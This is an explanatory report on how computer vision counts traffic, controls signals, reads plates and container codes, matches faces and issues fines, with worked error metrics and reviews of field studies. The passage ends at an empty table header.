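# Computer vision in city monitoring, traffic management and logistics: uses and reliability

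## How does a camera system turn video into a count, an alert or a fine?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are and, in video, how they move. Cities use it to count traffic and set signals. Police forces use it to read licence plates and look for wanted faces, road authorities use it to fine drivers, and freight companies use it to identify containers, guide robots and supervise their van drivers. The software often runs on images from cameras that were already in place. C2SMART's *Computer Vision* describes how researchers at a New York University transport centre took a snapshot every 30 minutes from more than 900 public traffic cameras in and around the city's congestion pricing zone, and used the pictures to estimate the density of cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on the streets.

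In nearly all of these uses, software finds the objects in each frame, follows them from frame to frame, and applies a rule that somebody has written for that camera.

### From a frame to a track

A frame of video is stored as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A detector turns this grid into a list of objects. It is a neural network, a program whose millions of internal settings come from training on images in which people have drawn a rectangle round every car, person or parcel and labelled it. For each new frame, the detector produces its own rectangles, called bounding boxes, and gives each one a class, such as "car" or "truck", and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the network assigns that class. Classification therefore tends to happen in the same pass as detection, though a system may send the cut-out box to a second network to check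 a finer detail, such as whether the driver is holding a phone.

Many systems use a family of detectors called YOLO ("you only look once"), which process the whole frame in one pass and are therefore fast enough for live video. Appiah Boadu (2026), in *Real-Time Traffic Density Estimation*, trained nine YOLO detectors and one competing detector on the same 4,001 annotated frames and tested them on 858 others. The fastest processed 258 frames a second and the most accurate 56, but the ten differed little in accuracy. A city with modest hardware may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a faster detector, although the speeds were measured on a graphics processor, not on the small computers in roadside cabinets.

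A list of boxes has no memory. One car crossing the view produces a fresh box in each of 25 or 30 frames a second, and a program that simply added up boxes would count it hundreds of times. A tracker solves this by predicting where each box should appear next and pairing the prediction with the new boxes, by overlap and sometimes also by appearance. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

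IoU = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

The overlap score is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Boxes paired from frame to frame form a track, and each track gets a number. If a lorry hides a car for a second, the tracker may give the car a new number when it reappears, and the car is then counted twice. Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026), in *Intelligent Traffic Monitoring with YOLOv11*, ran two common trackers on a 31-second clip that showed 61 cars, and one counted 64 and the other 63.

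The system needs a rule to turn tracks into an output. The simplest rule counts each track once, when it crosses a line drawn across the road. Sherifi and colleagues instead counted a vehicle once it had stayed inside a zone for five frames with a score of at least 0.7. Appiah Boadu adds a map of the road surface and keeps a vehicle only if at least half of its box lies on the road, which excludes cars in driveways and on pavements. An optional second filter discards vehicles that do not move, which removes cars parked at the roadside but would presumably also remove cars queuing in a jam.

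Such choices affect the result as much as the detector does. Abdelwahab, Al-Ariny and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent ROI-Based Vehicle Counting Framework for Automated Traffic Monitoring*, placed counting lines at many positions across the same videos and found that accuracy depended on the line's position. The best position changed little over time for any one camera, but it differed between cameras because in one view the outer lanes left the frame near the lens and in another an obstacle hid the middle of the road. Fitting the software to one camera's view by drawing zones and setting delays and thresholds is called site calibration. Abdelwahab and colleagues automated it and reached 100% accuracy on most of their videos, but the test was very favourable because they calibrated on about the first 70% of each clip and counted on the rest of the same clip.

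### Reading plates and container codes

A licence plate reader starts by locating the plate, the way any detector locates an object. In the classic sequence described in *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025), the system then splits the plate into separate characters and recognises each one, a step called optical character recognition (OCR). Newer networks read the plate as a whole and learn from examples what a valid plate looks like.

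Software reads number plates more accurately when it first locates the plate and then enlarges and sharpens it. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested an OCR program on 114 still images. It read 15.8% of the plates exactly when it searched the whole picture, and 36.0% after these steps. Video helps further, since a passing car offers many chances to read the same plate. On 33 clips, the best single frame gave the right text in 22 cases, and a vote among all the frames, weighted by the program's confidence in each, gave it in 27. Voting could not correct most of the remaining errors because the program had misread those plates in almost every frame, for example by reading an S as a 5.

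The format of a plate provides another check. Dumitru and Spînu discard any reading that does not fit the Romanian pattern. *Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) replaces characters to make the reading fit the British pattern, for example by changing a letter O to a zero where a digit belongs. Neither method can catch an 8 misread as a 3, because both are digits and the misread plate still fits the pattern. That plate may belong to another driver. If it is also on a hot list of plates that trigger an alert, such as those of stolen cars, the police stop the wrong person.

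Freight container codes are better protected against misreading. According to the Bureau International des Containers' *Container Check Digit Calculator*, each container has three letters for the owner, one for the type of equipment, six digits of serial number and a check digit calculated from the other ten characters. The international standard, ISO 6346, gives every letter a value (C is 13, Q is 28, S is 30, U is 32), multiplies the ten values by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by 11. For CSQU305438 the sum is 6,185 and the remainder is 3, so the full code is CSQU3054383. If software misreads the second 3 as an 8, the sum becomes 7,465 and the remainder 7, which doesn't match the printed 3. Misreading one digit of the serial number always changes the remainder, and the error goes undetected only if the remainder changes from 0 to 10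 or from 10 to 0, because the standard writes both as 0.

*TRUDI and TITUS* (Gülsoylu, Kelm and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads this code in ports. It outlines each container, finds and reads the text inside the outline, and tests whether the code complies with the standard. When a code fails, the system records its location so that somebody can inspect it. Outlining the container first keeps the system from assigning a background container's code to the one in front, which is a risk in yards where containers are stacked side by side.

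### Comparing faces

A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes three steps in facial recognition. The software finds a face in the picture, converts its features into a numerical template, and computes a similarity score between that template and others in a database. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, a template consists of 512 numbers, produced by a network that is trained to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. The system accepts a match only if the distance between two templates is below 1.0 and their similarity is above 0.4. Dumitru and Spînu present this as a double safeguard, but the second condition never rejects anybody, because by their own formula, similarity = 1 − distance²/2, a distance below 1.0 already implies a similarity above 0.5.

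When police use facial recognition live, a camera films a street and the software compares each passing face with a watchlist of faces that officers have chosen for the occasion. If the best score exceeds the threshold, the system raises an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures before deciding whether to approach. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, notes that the system can recognise faces only in a "zone of recognition", the part of the camera's view where faces are sharp and large enough. It also gives examples of the two rates that describe such a system. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system correctly alerts to nine, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 90%. If one in every 1,000 passers-by sets off an alert without being on the list, the false positive identification rate (FPIR)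 is 0.1%.

The length of the watchlist enters into the second figure. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a 2022 note from the US standards institute, derives the relation for software that compares a face with each entry in turn. Let FMR be the false match rate, the chance that two different people score above the threshold, and N the number of faces on the list. A passer-by escapes a false alert only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold, so

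FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR while that product is small

If the false match rate is one in a million (an invented figure), a list of 100 faces produces a false alert for one passer-by in 10,000, and a list of 10,000 faces for one in 100. With most search software, the false alert rate rises with the length of the list in this way. A sizeable minority of programs do not follow this pattern, and some of them adjust their scores to keep the rate flat as the list grows.

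### Models that answer in words

A conventional detector recognises only the classes in its training images. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and reply in words, are less restricted, so an operator can type "a van blocking the cycle path" without anyone having collected a thousand pictures of vans on cycle paths. Vendors have been adding these models to their products quickly. Milestone Systems' *Milestone Launches Vision Language Model (VLM)* (2025) announced a model for traffic video that writes summaries which staff can search. The company had adapted it on 75,000 hours of footage, and Genoa and Dubuque were preparing to use it, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Milestone Systems Launches Traffic-Focused Vision Language Model*. 3dEYE, another vendor, said in November 2026 that its customers could turn any typed search into a round-the-clock alert. NVIDIA's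 *How Vision AI Agents Work in Smart City Applications* also proposes using such models to double-check alerts.

These are sellers' descriptions of what their products do, and they contain no evidence about errors. A likely difficulty is that staff can set a threshold on a detector's score, but a model that answers "yes" in words gives no score unless its maker exposes one. In the research paper *VLALight*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a model that changes traffic lights directly from the video of several roadside cameras, without a separate count, and tested it on seven datasets of real traffic flows.

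### Five outputs and the price of a mistake

Whatever the technique, the system produces a statistic, a control signal, an alert to staff, a penalty or the movement of a robot.

| Output | Cities | Traffic | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Pedestrians on a shopping street | Vehicles per hour at a junction | Containers standing in a yard |
| Control signal | Green light for a person waiting to cross | Signal timing that follows the queues | Gate that opens for a booked lorry |
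| Alert to staff | Passer-by who resembles a face on a watchlist | Car at a standstill in a tunnel | Container code that fails its check |
| Penalty | Citation for a neglected property | Fine for holding a phone | Lost bonus for a van driver |
| Robot's movement | Delivery robot that stops for a child | Driverless car that brakes | Arm that lifts a parcel off a belt |

Errors do the least harm in statistics, because random ones partly cancel in a total. Only a steady bias, such as failing to count trucks every night, misleads planners. A wrong control signal makes some drivers or pedestrians wait, and the next cycle may correct it. A false alert takes up staff time, and a false face match may also lead an officer to stop an innocent person. A missed alert can mean that nobody comes to help, for example when a car has stopped in a tunnel.

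When a system wrongly reports an offence, an identifiable person must pay the penalty or prove the machine wrong, whereas a missed offence only goes unpunished. The steps between the camera and the fine therefore matter a great deal. Dallas has put cameras on its trash trucks to look for breaches of property rules, and *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* (Brown, 2026) reported that the nearly 4,000 notices came with just 57 citations. A robot has no time for such steps because its arm or brakes act within a fraction of a second. If it detects an obstacle that isn't there, work stops, and if it misses a person, that person may get hurt.

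### Measuring the errors

Take a roadside camera that looks for drivers holding a phone. A false positive is a phone that it reports in an empty hand. A false negative is a phone that it misses. Write TP (true positives) for the correct reports, FP for the false positives, FN for the false negatives and TN (true negatives) for the drivers without a phone whom the system rightly passes over. Then

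precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it reports. Totals cannot replace them, because errors can cancel out. The clip with 61 cars also showed 13 trucks, and Sherifi and colleagues' system counted 63 cars and 11 trucks. The total of 74 vehicles was correct, probably because the system counted two trucks as cars. The paper records this as a counting accuracy of 103.28% for cars. In another clip the system found four of seven trucks, a recall of 57%, but the paper gives 0.70 because it divides seven by ten. The paper's "false positive ratio" divides the surplus cars by the number of cars, whereas the false positive rate would divide them by the number of things that were not cars. Published figures need this kind of checking before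 anyone compares them.

The threshold is the score above which the system reports a detection or a match. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real cases. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which used police video, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 lowered the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 1.20% to zero and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 93.8% to 83.1%. Dumitru and Spînu found the same trade-off in a fire and smoke detector. On still images, stricter filters for score, size and colour cut false alarms from 19.4% of harmless pictures to 8.9%, but also cut the share of real fires and smoke detected from 89.7% to 53.6%.

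A stricter setting only trades fewer false alarms for more missed events, but using more evidence can improve that trade-off. Dumitru and Spînu ran the detector on video and also required a detection to persist over several frames. This combination raised a false alarm on one of 25 harmless clips, compared with 13 for the detector alone, and still caught 23 of the 24 clips with fire or smoke. The samples are small, but the difference in false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance.

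Since every threshold gives a different pair of precision and recall, researchers like a single figure that covers them all. They sort a detector's reports of one class by score, lower the threshold step by step, and plot precision p against recall r. The area under that curve is the average precision (AP) of the class, and the mean over all C classes is the mean average precision (mAP):

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, with r from 0 to 1

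mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_C) / C

A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the hand-drawn one sufficiently. For mAP@50, the overlap (IoU) must be at least 0.5, while mAP@50–95 averages the results at ten limits from 0.50 to 0.95. An mAP@50 score can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Appiah Boadu's best detector scores a mediocre-looking 0.636, but this is the average of about 0.95 for vehicles and about 0.3 for the road surface, which the system does not need to detect once it has its map. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector scores 0.943 on mAP@50 but 0.696 on mAP@50–95 because its boxes fit the weapons only roughly. This hardly matters for an alarm, but it would matter for a robot that had to grip the object.

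None of these figures tells a driver how likely it is that a flag is deserved. That depends also on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything the camera sees. An invented example shows how strongly. Of 100,000 drivers who pass a camera, 1,000 hold a phone. The system has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 of the 1,000 drivers with a phone, and 1% of the other 99,000, which is 990 people. Of 1,940 flags, 950 are right, so the precision is 49%. In general, with recall R, false positive rate F and base rate b,

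precision = R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

If 10,000 of the drivers held a phone, the same camera would correctly flag 9,500 drivers and wrongly flag 900, for a precision of 91%. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of its current value.

For the same reason, a detector's precision in a laboratory is a poor guide to its precision on a street. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector had a precision of 94.3% on 2,191 test images, four out of five of which contained a weapon. A station camera may film for weeks without a weapon appearing, and every alarm raised in that time is false.

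## How well do cameras measure traffic and control signals?

Since the 1970s road authorities have counted traffic with inductive loops, coils of wire buried in the road surface. When a car's metal body passes over a coil, the current in it changes and equipment in a roadside cabinet registers a vehicle. Loops work in darkness and fog, but a crew has to cut the road open to install them. Grossman, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota*, estimated that loops cost up to 1.5 times as much to install as cameras and similar devices, but concluded that no other method yet matches a well-placed loop. Minnesota's road authorities are nevertheless moving to cameras and radar, partly for the cost, partly because vehicles now contain more non-ferrous material, and partly to detect pedestrians and cyclists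 too.

### Loops, lines and queues drawn on a picture

A camera system replaces the wire coil with a virtual loop, a shape that an engineer draws on the image. When the box around a detected vehicle enters the loop, the software sends the signal controller the same on-or-off message as a wire loop. Virtual loops also follow the layout of wire loops. *Network-Level Vehicle Delay Estimation at Heterogeneous Signalized Intersections* (2025) describes camera-equipped junctions in Pima County, Arizona, where the lanes going straight on have a long "presence" zone at the stop line to detect waiting vehicles and a short "advance" zone upstream to detect approaching ones. Left-turn lanes have only a presence zone, and a single zone often covers several lanes.

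Counting turning movements requires detecting each vehicle as it crosses one line entering the junction and another leaving it. Moomen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Signalized Intersection Performance Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence*, built such a counter for Louisiana's transport department. Their software checks nine points on each vehicle's bounding box (the corners, the midpoints of the edges and the centre) against the lines, keeps the earliest entry and the latest exit, and adds one to the count for that pair of roads. The box of a car waiting on a line may wobble back and forth across it, which would look like a U-turn, so the software counts a U-turn only if the two crossings are at least five seconds apart.

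To measure queues in vehicles rather than metres, the same researchers draw a polygon around each lane and count the detection boxes whose centres lie inside it. The software updates the figure only after the new count has held for a set number of frames, so a single missed detection does not change it. The formula does not test speed, so a car moving through the polygon on green also counts as part of the queue.

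Measuring speed takes another step, because a car that moves 50 pixels in a second may be crawling past the camera or racing along in the distance. An engineer picks at least four points whose real positions on the road are known, such as the corners of lane markings. From these the software calculates a homography, a set of nine numbers that converts a position (u, v) in the picture into a position (X, Y) on the road:

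X = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

Y = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

speed = distance between two road positions / time between the two frames

The conversion from image position to road position is accurate only for points on the road surface. A point on a vehicle at height z appears farther from the camera by a factor of H / (H − z), where H is the camera's height. If the camera is 7 metres up and the software tracks a point 1.5 metres above the ground, it overstates the speed by 27%. With the camera at 15 metres, the error is 11%. Survey errors in the reference points also distort the measured speed, so an authority that relies on camera speeds needs to check them against radar or a timed stretch of road at each site.

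### Right totals and wrong vehicles

If a system misses 10 of 100 vehicles and counts 10 others twice, the errors cancel out and a planner still gets the correct number of vehicles per hour. Errors between cars and trucks cancelled out this way in Sherifi and colleagues' clip. But if the missed vehicles are in the left-turn lane and the double-counted ones are in the next lane, an engineer who sets the signals from these figures will give the left turn too little green time.

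Accurate detection in single frames does not guarantee an accurate count. A car that stays in view for four seconds appears in about 100 frames. A detector that finds it in only 60 of them may still produce one unbroken track and a correct count, while one that finds it in 98 may cause a double count if the tracker gives the car a new number after the missed frames. *Proposing a Comprehensive Evaluation Method for AI-Based Traffic Detection System and Post-Processing* (2022) criticizes the usual frame-level scores for this reason. The system in its case study counted too many vehicles until the researchers added a rule about headway, the time gap between one vehicle and the next. The rule presumably removes a second count that follows the first too closely to be another car. It reduced the error to 3.8% or less in every condition tested.

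*Evaluating AI-Based Video Analytics for Traffic Engineering* (Cvitanić, Maljković and Vrdoljak, 2026) is the best recent comparison of commercial tools. It tested four tools on the same 30-minute recording of one approach to a junction with traffic lights in Split, Croatia, filmed on a weekday afternoon. Two observers independently counted 871 vehicles at the stop line, 65 of them motorcycles.

| Tool | Vehicles counted | Share of 871 | Main weakness |
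|---|---|---|---|
| StreetLogic Pro | 871 | 100% | Gives only counts and directions |
| DataFromSky | 842 | 97% | Missed 21 of 65 motorcycles |
| CVEDIA RT Studio, default settings | 811 | 93% | Missed many small vehicles |
| CVEDIA RT Studio, tuned settings | Not stated | 99% | Needs an expert user |
| Camlytics Single | Not stated | About 70% at its best line | Lost vehicles that slowed or stopped |

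The perfect score means that the tool's total matched the observers' total. The researchers did not compare the two counts vehicle by vehicle, so misses and double counts could have cancelled out, although the tool did reach the same total from a second camera.

DataFromSky's 97% is for all vehicles together. At the stop lines, it found about 99% of the cars and larger vehicles but only 68% of the motorcycles, whose tracks broke off near the edge of the picture, where they appeared smallest. At lines nearer the middle of the view, it recorded every motorcycle. At the stop-line rates, the total for a street where half the traffic was motorcycles would be about 17% too low.

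The researchers raised CVEDIA RT Studio's score from 93% to 99% by keeping the video's full resolution, choosing the slower "Accurate" mode and raising two sensitivity settings. They tuned and tested these settings on the same recording, so the gain would probably be smaller at a new site.

Camlytics Single did worst at the stop line, where it often lost the bounding boxes around slowing and stopped vehicles. The vehicles were also smaller in the picture than its maker recommends, and it scored above 90% on a close-up video. All these results come from one approach to the junction in ideal weather. An earlier attempt with loosely mounted cameras in high wind gave unusable data, and a drone had been ruled out partly because of gulls.

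Video can also supply the quantities from which engineers calculate signal timings. One is the saturation flow, the number of vehicles per lane that would cross the stop line in an hour of continuous green:

saturation flow = 3,600 / average gap in seconds between cars in a moving queue

From DataFromSky's tracks, Cvitanić and colleagues obtained an average gap of 2.152 seconds, which gives 1,673 vehicles an hour, against 1,663 by the standard manual method. They also measured control delay, the extra travel time that the signal causes, including slowing down and speeding up. It was 20.7 seconds per vehicle from the video and 19.7 by the manual method, which itself estimates part of the delay from correction factors. Delay figures from different products may not be comparable. The Pima County system, for example, reports only stop delay, which leaves out time lost braking and accelerating.

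The Louisiana evaluation covers more junctions, but its results need more careful interpretation. The abstract says that the test videos came from Louisiana, but only the drone clips were filmed there. The fixed-camera clips came from public collections filmed in Iowa and in Bellevue, Washington. Moomen and colleagues report that, of the 3,124 vehicles that passed in 80 minutes of footage from four fixed cameras, the software counted 3,017 correctly and missed 107. It also counted 19 things that were not vehicles, which left its total 2.8% too low. Misses outnumbered false counts by more than five to one, so a longer count would not average out the error. The detector distinguishes cars, trucks and buses, but the published results don't give a separate error for each class.

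Some of the drone figures must be wrong, so the fixed-camera clips are the better guide. One drone clip of 3 minutes 48 seconds reportedly shows 1,282 vehicles, more than five a second. At the saturation flow measured in Split, that would take about twelve lanes discharging without a pause. The clip's reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 99.62%, but its counts give 97.8%.

The Louisiana software measured queues with an average accuracy of 98.6% at three junctions, checked by hand every ten seconds. The queues were short, and the longest the study describes was seven vehicles. At one junction, the true queues in 23 checks of three lanes added up to 42 vehicles, and one lane's perfect score was based on only two vehicles. Long queues are harder to measure because, as Cvitanić and colleagues point out, cameras on signal poles often do not cover the whole queue at peak times.

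In Istanbul, cameras already feed signal controllers. *Video Detector* (Şen, Gümüşkaya and Pazar, 2026) describes a system that handles up to four cameras at a junction and sends the state of its virtual loops to the existing controller. Istanbul's traffic technology company, ISBAK, funded the work and helped to install the system. The paper shows it running at night, in rain and in snow and calls it stable, but gives no test length, reference count or counting error. The reported 86.8% is the share of boxes in test images that the detector found and classified correctly, which, for the reasons above, is not the share of vehicles detected at a junction. Bicycles supplied only 328 of roughly 275,000 labels in the image collection for the system's later versions, so weak performance on cyclists is likely. The junctions also use an old detector, because regulatory and operational constraints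 on changing signal equipment kept the team from replacing it.

Şen and colleagues estimate that a camera system costs €1,200 to €1,800 per junction over five years, against €3,000 to €6,000 for loops. The comparison leaves out electricity and communications, and they say in one place that they assume existing cameras and in another that they include the cost of cameras. Upkeep may matter more than either of these problems. Signal operators told Grossman and colleagues in interviews that site visits account for most of the cost of maintaining cameras.

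### From a detection to a green light

A signal that responds to traffic groups the junction's movements into phases, and all movements in a phase get a green light together. The example below uses the usual logic with invented but typical settings.

1. A vehicle enters the presence zone of an approach that has red. The controller stores a "call", which is a request for green.
2. When the current phase ends, the controller gives green to the next phase that has a call and skips any phase that has none.
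3. The new phase runs for a minimum time, say 7 seconds.
4. After that, every vehicle that enters a zone restarts a 3-second timer. If the timer runs out, the green ends.
5. If vehicles keep coming while another phase has a call, the green ends at a maximum, say 40 seconds.

Adaptive signals go beyond these fixed rules and recalculate the timings. InSync, for instance, uses cameras and has no fixed cycle, so it can skip or repeat a phase. Its junctions exchange information about approaching traffic so that a group of cars meets one green light after another.

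If a camera misses a vehicle waiting at a red light, the controller receives no call for green, and a driver on a quiet side street may wait until another vehicle arrives or lose patience and drive through. If it misses vehicles during green, the timer runs out too early and the light changes while a queue is still moving. A false detection, caused by a shadow or headlight glare for example, stops the main road for an empty side street. A detection that stays on after the car has left keeps the light green until its maximum time.

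A false pedestrian detection only delays traffic, but a pedestrian the camera misses may wait through repeated signal cycles if there is no button to request a walk signal. Some crossings also use detection to extend the clearance time for people still on the road, and a miss there cuts the time short for slow walkers.

Such errors were common in older field tests. *Evaluation of Stop Bar Video Detection Accuracy at Signalized Intersections* (Rhodes, Bullock and colleagues, 2006) found that video in Indiana produced more false and missed detections than loops on most signal phases, and that at night it detected vehicles one to three seconds early because headlights reflected off the road. In *Changes in Video Detection Performance at Signalized Intersections under Different Illumination Conditions*, false calls at the stop line reached 51% at dusk, and one of three systems missed up to 29%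 of vehicles. Today's neural networks differ greatly from those products, so these percentages no longer apply. In more recent work by Grossman and colleagues, however, glare still made cameras register cars early or late, though the effect was minor.

The pattern of missed vehicles matters as well as their number. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) simulated an adaptive signal that used data from sensors on automated cars, not from roadside cameras. When the simulation dropped vehicles at random, average delay over four runs was about 15% higher than with perfect detection. When it dropped a similar number in realistic clusters, delay was 29% or 51% higher, depending on the version of the sensor model. A lorry that hides the lane beyond it leaves a persistent gap in the data, so the controller underestimates the delay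 there. Four runs are a small sample, and in one of them a clustered version did better than perfect detection. But roadside cameras also lose vehicles behind lorries, so the same problem should affect them.

When detection fails completely, the controller commonly defaults to recall, in which every phase gets green in every cycle as though vehicles were waiting. This keeps vehicles from getting stuck at a red light, but it also gives green time to empty roads. Grossman and colleagues report that Minnesota had to put several junctions on recall in the cold winter of 2021. In interviews, operators blamed wind, snow and rain for most failures. At six junctions in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area, one of two camera products was less prone to blocked lenses, but neither did better in all conditions. The researchers recommend heated shields, a yearly check and another check after every major storm.

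Even when a camera's picture is perfect, its network connection may fail. In Salford, next to Manchester, the British company VivaCity controlled traffic signals using roadside sensors that sent their detections to a remote server. According to a project report from UKTIN (2023), Britain's telecoms innovation network, the system chooses an action every 0.6 seconds. Whenever a sensor loses its connection, the software substitutes a fail-safe value, which keeps the junction safe but leaves the control program unable to detect any vehicles or pedestrians there. On the public 4G network, two junctions had an acceptable connection 95% and 97% of the time. A third, on an experimental private 5G network, had one only 61% of the time.

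### Effects on delay

In an older independent evaluation, *Evaluation of the Virginia Department of Transportation Adaptive Signal Control Technology Pilot*, Fontaine, Ma and Hu (2015) studied the camera-fed signal system InSync on 13 roads for the state's own research centre. They drove GPS-equipped cars along every road for six hours before and six hours after the switch to InSync, and at some sites they also tracked Bluetooth devices for weeks. Traffic on the main road generally improved unless the road was already overloaded, already worked well or had features that break up groups of cars. Delays on side streets generally rose, but overall travel time usually still improved.

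Some of the gain in the study may come from replacing signal timings that were three to five years out of date, rather than from constant adaptation. The benefit-cost ratios also leave out maintenance costs, which Fontaine and colleagues say makes them optimistic.

They also found 17% fewer crashes at the junctions. Since authorities often treat a junction after an unusually bad year, a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the treatment with a fall that would have happened anyway. The researchers corrected for this with the empirical Bayes method:

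expected crashes = w × predicted crashes + (1 − w) × observed crashes

The prediction comes from a model of similar junctions with similar traffic, and the weight w depends on how reliable that model is. The researchers then adjusted the result for traffic in the later period and compared it with the crashes that occurred. The 17% measures the change from the old timings to adaptive control. It does not show that cameras detect vehicles better than loops, because loops could have supplied the same program.

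Elsewhere, the size of the gain depends heavily on what adaptive control is compared with. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* describes field tests in which average travel times showed no clear difference between adaptive control and ordinary coordination, where neighbouring signals follow a common plan. In Salford, journey times at a pair of junctions under VivaCity's system were 13% below the average under SCOOT, an older British adaptive system, on the same weekdays. At a simpler pedestrian crossing, the reduction was 5% on a Friday and 6% on a Wednesday. VivaCity measured these reductions itself, using its own sensors over a few days, and ordinary variation between days could account for part of them.

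In Cambridge, the same company's system was tested against MOVA, another established control program, which engineers had just recalibrated. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, the local digital programme, motor traffic had similar journey times under both. The company says its cameras detect pedestrians and cyclists better, which would allow a city to give them priority, but Connecting Cambridgeshire's page gives no figures for this. A city with neglected signals may therefore gain a good deal from a new system, but it may get much of the same benefit more cheaply by retuning the signals it has.

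### Stopped vehicles, crashes and near misses

Software can also use the vehicle tracks used to control signals to detect a car stopped in a tunnel or on a motorway. It converts each track into road positions and raises an alarm if, for example, a vehicle moves less than 2 metres in 20 seconds where vehicles should not stop. Crashes are harder to define, so programs look for signs such as a sudden stop, overlapping bounding boxes or a vehicle at an odd angle. Three numbers describe how well such a system performs: the share of real incidents it reports, the number of false alarms per camera per day, and the time from incident to alarm.

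A shorter waiting time brings help sooner but sets off more false alarms for slow queues. The number of false alarms in a control room also grows with the number of cameras. With 300 cameras and one false alarm per camera per day, a false alarm sounds about every five minutes. If five vehicles a day really break down and the system reports all of them, fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

A system that counts vehicles well may still be unreliable as an incident alarm. In Split, Camlytics Single detected fewer than half of the vehicles where traffic crawled or stood and a larger share where it flowed, whereas an incident alarm needs to work best in slow or stopped traffic. A likely reason is that some older methods look for changes against a fixed background, and a car that stands long enough becomes part of that background. An authority should therefore test an alarm with vehicles that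 stop, in the zones and at the distances where it will be used.

Near-miss analysis uses the tracks to look for danger before anyone gets hurt. Crashes at any one junction are so rare that the Virginia study drew on up to five years of earlier records, whereas close calls may happen every day. A common measure is the time to collision:

time to collision = distance between two road users / speed at which they approach each other

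The software reports a near miss when the time to collision falls below a limit, for example 1.5 seconds. Small errors in the boxes around vehicles can change the result. If two vehicles are 9 metres apart and closing at 5 metres a second, the time is 1.8 seconds and the software reports nothing. If one box extends 2 metres too far forward, the calculated time falls to 1.4 seconds and the software reports a near miss.

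*Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) reports this difficulty at a junction near the City College of New York. The study used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and so locates objects more directly than a camera can. Even so, the average precision for detection was about 90% for cars but only 60% for pedestrians and 55% for trucks. Human reviewers found that some of the near-miss candidates were false. Treating stationary vehicles differently and checking the clearance seen from above removed some of these, but in at least one case the boxes drawn around detected objects remained unstable in shape. The Louisiana study also filmed pedestrians, at six places in and around a university campus, but it only plots where their paths run close to those of vehicles and gives no near-miss count or error rate.

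Neither study compares its results with crash records, so they cannot show whether more near misses mean more crashes. The link is plausible, but busy junctions have more of both, so a near-miss count may reflect only the volume of traffic, which an ordinary traffic count already measures. Drivers who pass close to each other at low speed may also produce many near misses and few injuries. A proper test would rank junctions by near misses and check whether the ranking predicted crashes over the following years better than traffic volume alone. An authority without such a test for its own software can still compare near misses at one junction before and after a change of layout, as long as it keeps the same camera, limit and settings.

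## How often do cameras that issue fines get it wrong?

Cameras that issue fines detect and track vehicles the same way as cameras that count traffic. A fine also requires a picture clear enough to serve as evidence and a legal rule to apply to it, and the rule often depends on facts that a picture can't show.

### What the picture shows and what the law adds

Cameras that catch drivers holding phones are mounted above the road and photograph the inside of the car through the windscreen. Brown and Raj (2026), in *Harnessing AI*, describe a system in Queensland, Australia, that takes three pictures of each vehicle: one of the number plate, one of the driver's upper body from a shallow angle, and one of the driver's lap from a steeper angle. The exposure must be very short to avoid blur, so the camera lights the car with infrared and records a greyscale image. Brightness in that image depends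 on how strongly each material reflects infrared, so a dark garment may look very bright.

The same pictures are used to check for seat belts. According to Brown and Raj, the system looks for parallel straight edges running from the shoulder to the opposite hip. The belt can fail to show up if it reflects about as much infrared as the shirt behind it, if hair or a scarf covers it, or if sunlight overexposes the passenger's side. One Turkish study of belt detection left out all pictures taken between noon and 3 p.m. because of reflected sunlight, so its accuracy figure doesn't cover the hardest hours of the day.

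At a stop sign, the software tracks the car and checks whether it came to a halt before the line. The box the software draws around a stationary car shifts slightly from frame to frame, so the measured speed is rarely zero. In a video with 30 frames a second, a shift of 10 centimetres between two frames gives a measured speed of 3 metres a second, or 11 km/h. Measured over half a second, the same shift gives only 0.2 metres a second, but then the software cannot recognise a stop that lasted only a quarter of a second. Someone therefore has to set a maximum speed and a minimum duration for what counts as a stop.

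A camera can easily detect a car standing in a bus or cycle lane, but to determine whether the car is allowed there, the system has to compare its location with a map of the lanes and check the hours of operation and the exempt vehicles. If the map is out of date, the system can flag a legally parked car. Some exemptions are not in any database. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* reports that cameras in a 2026 pilot in Athens log every car that enters a bus or emergency lane, including those making way for an ambulance or obeying a police officer's hand signals.

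| Offence | What the pictures can show | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
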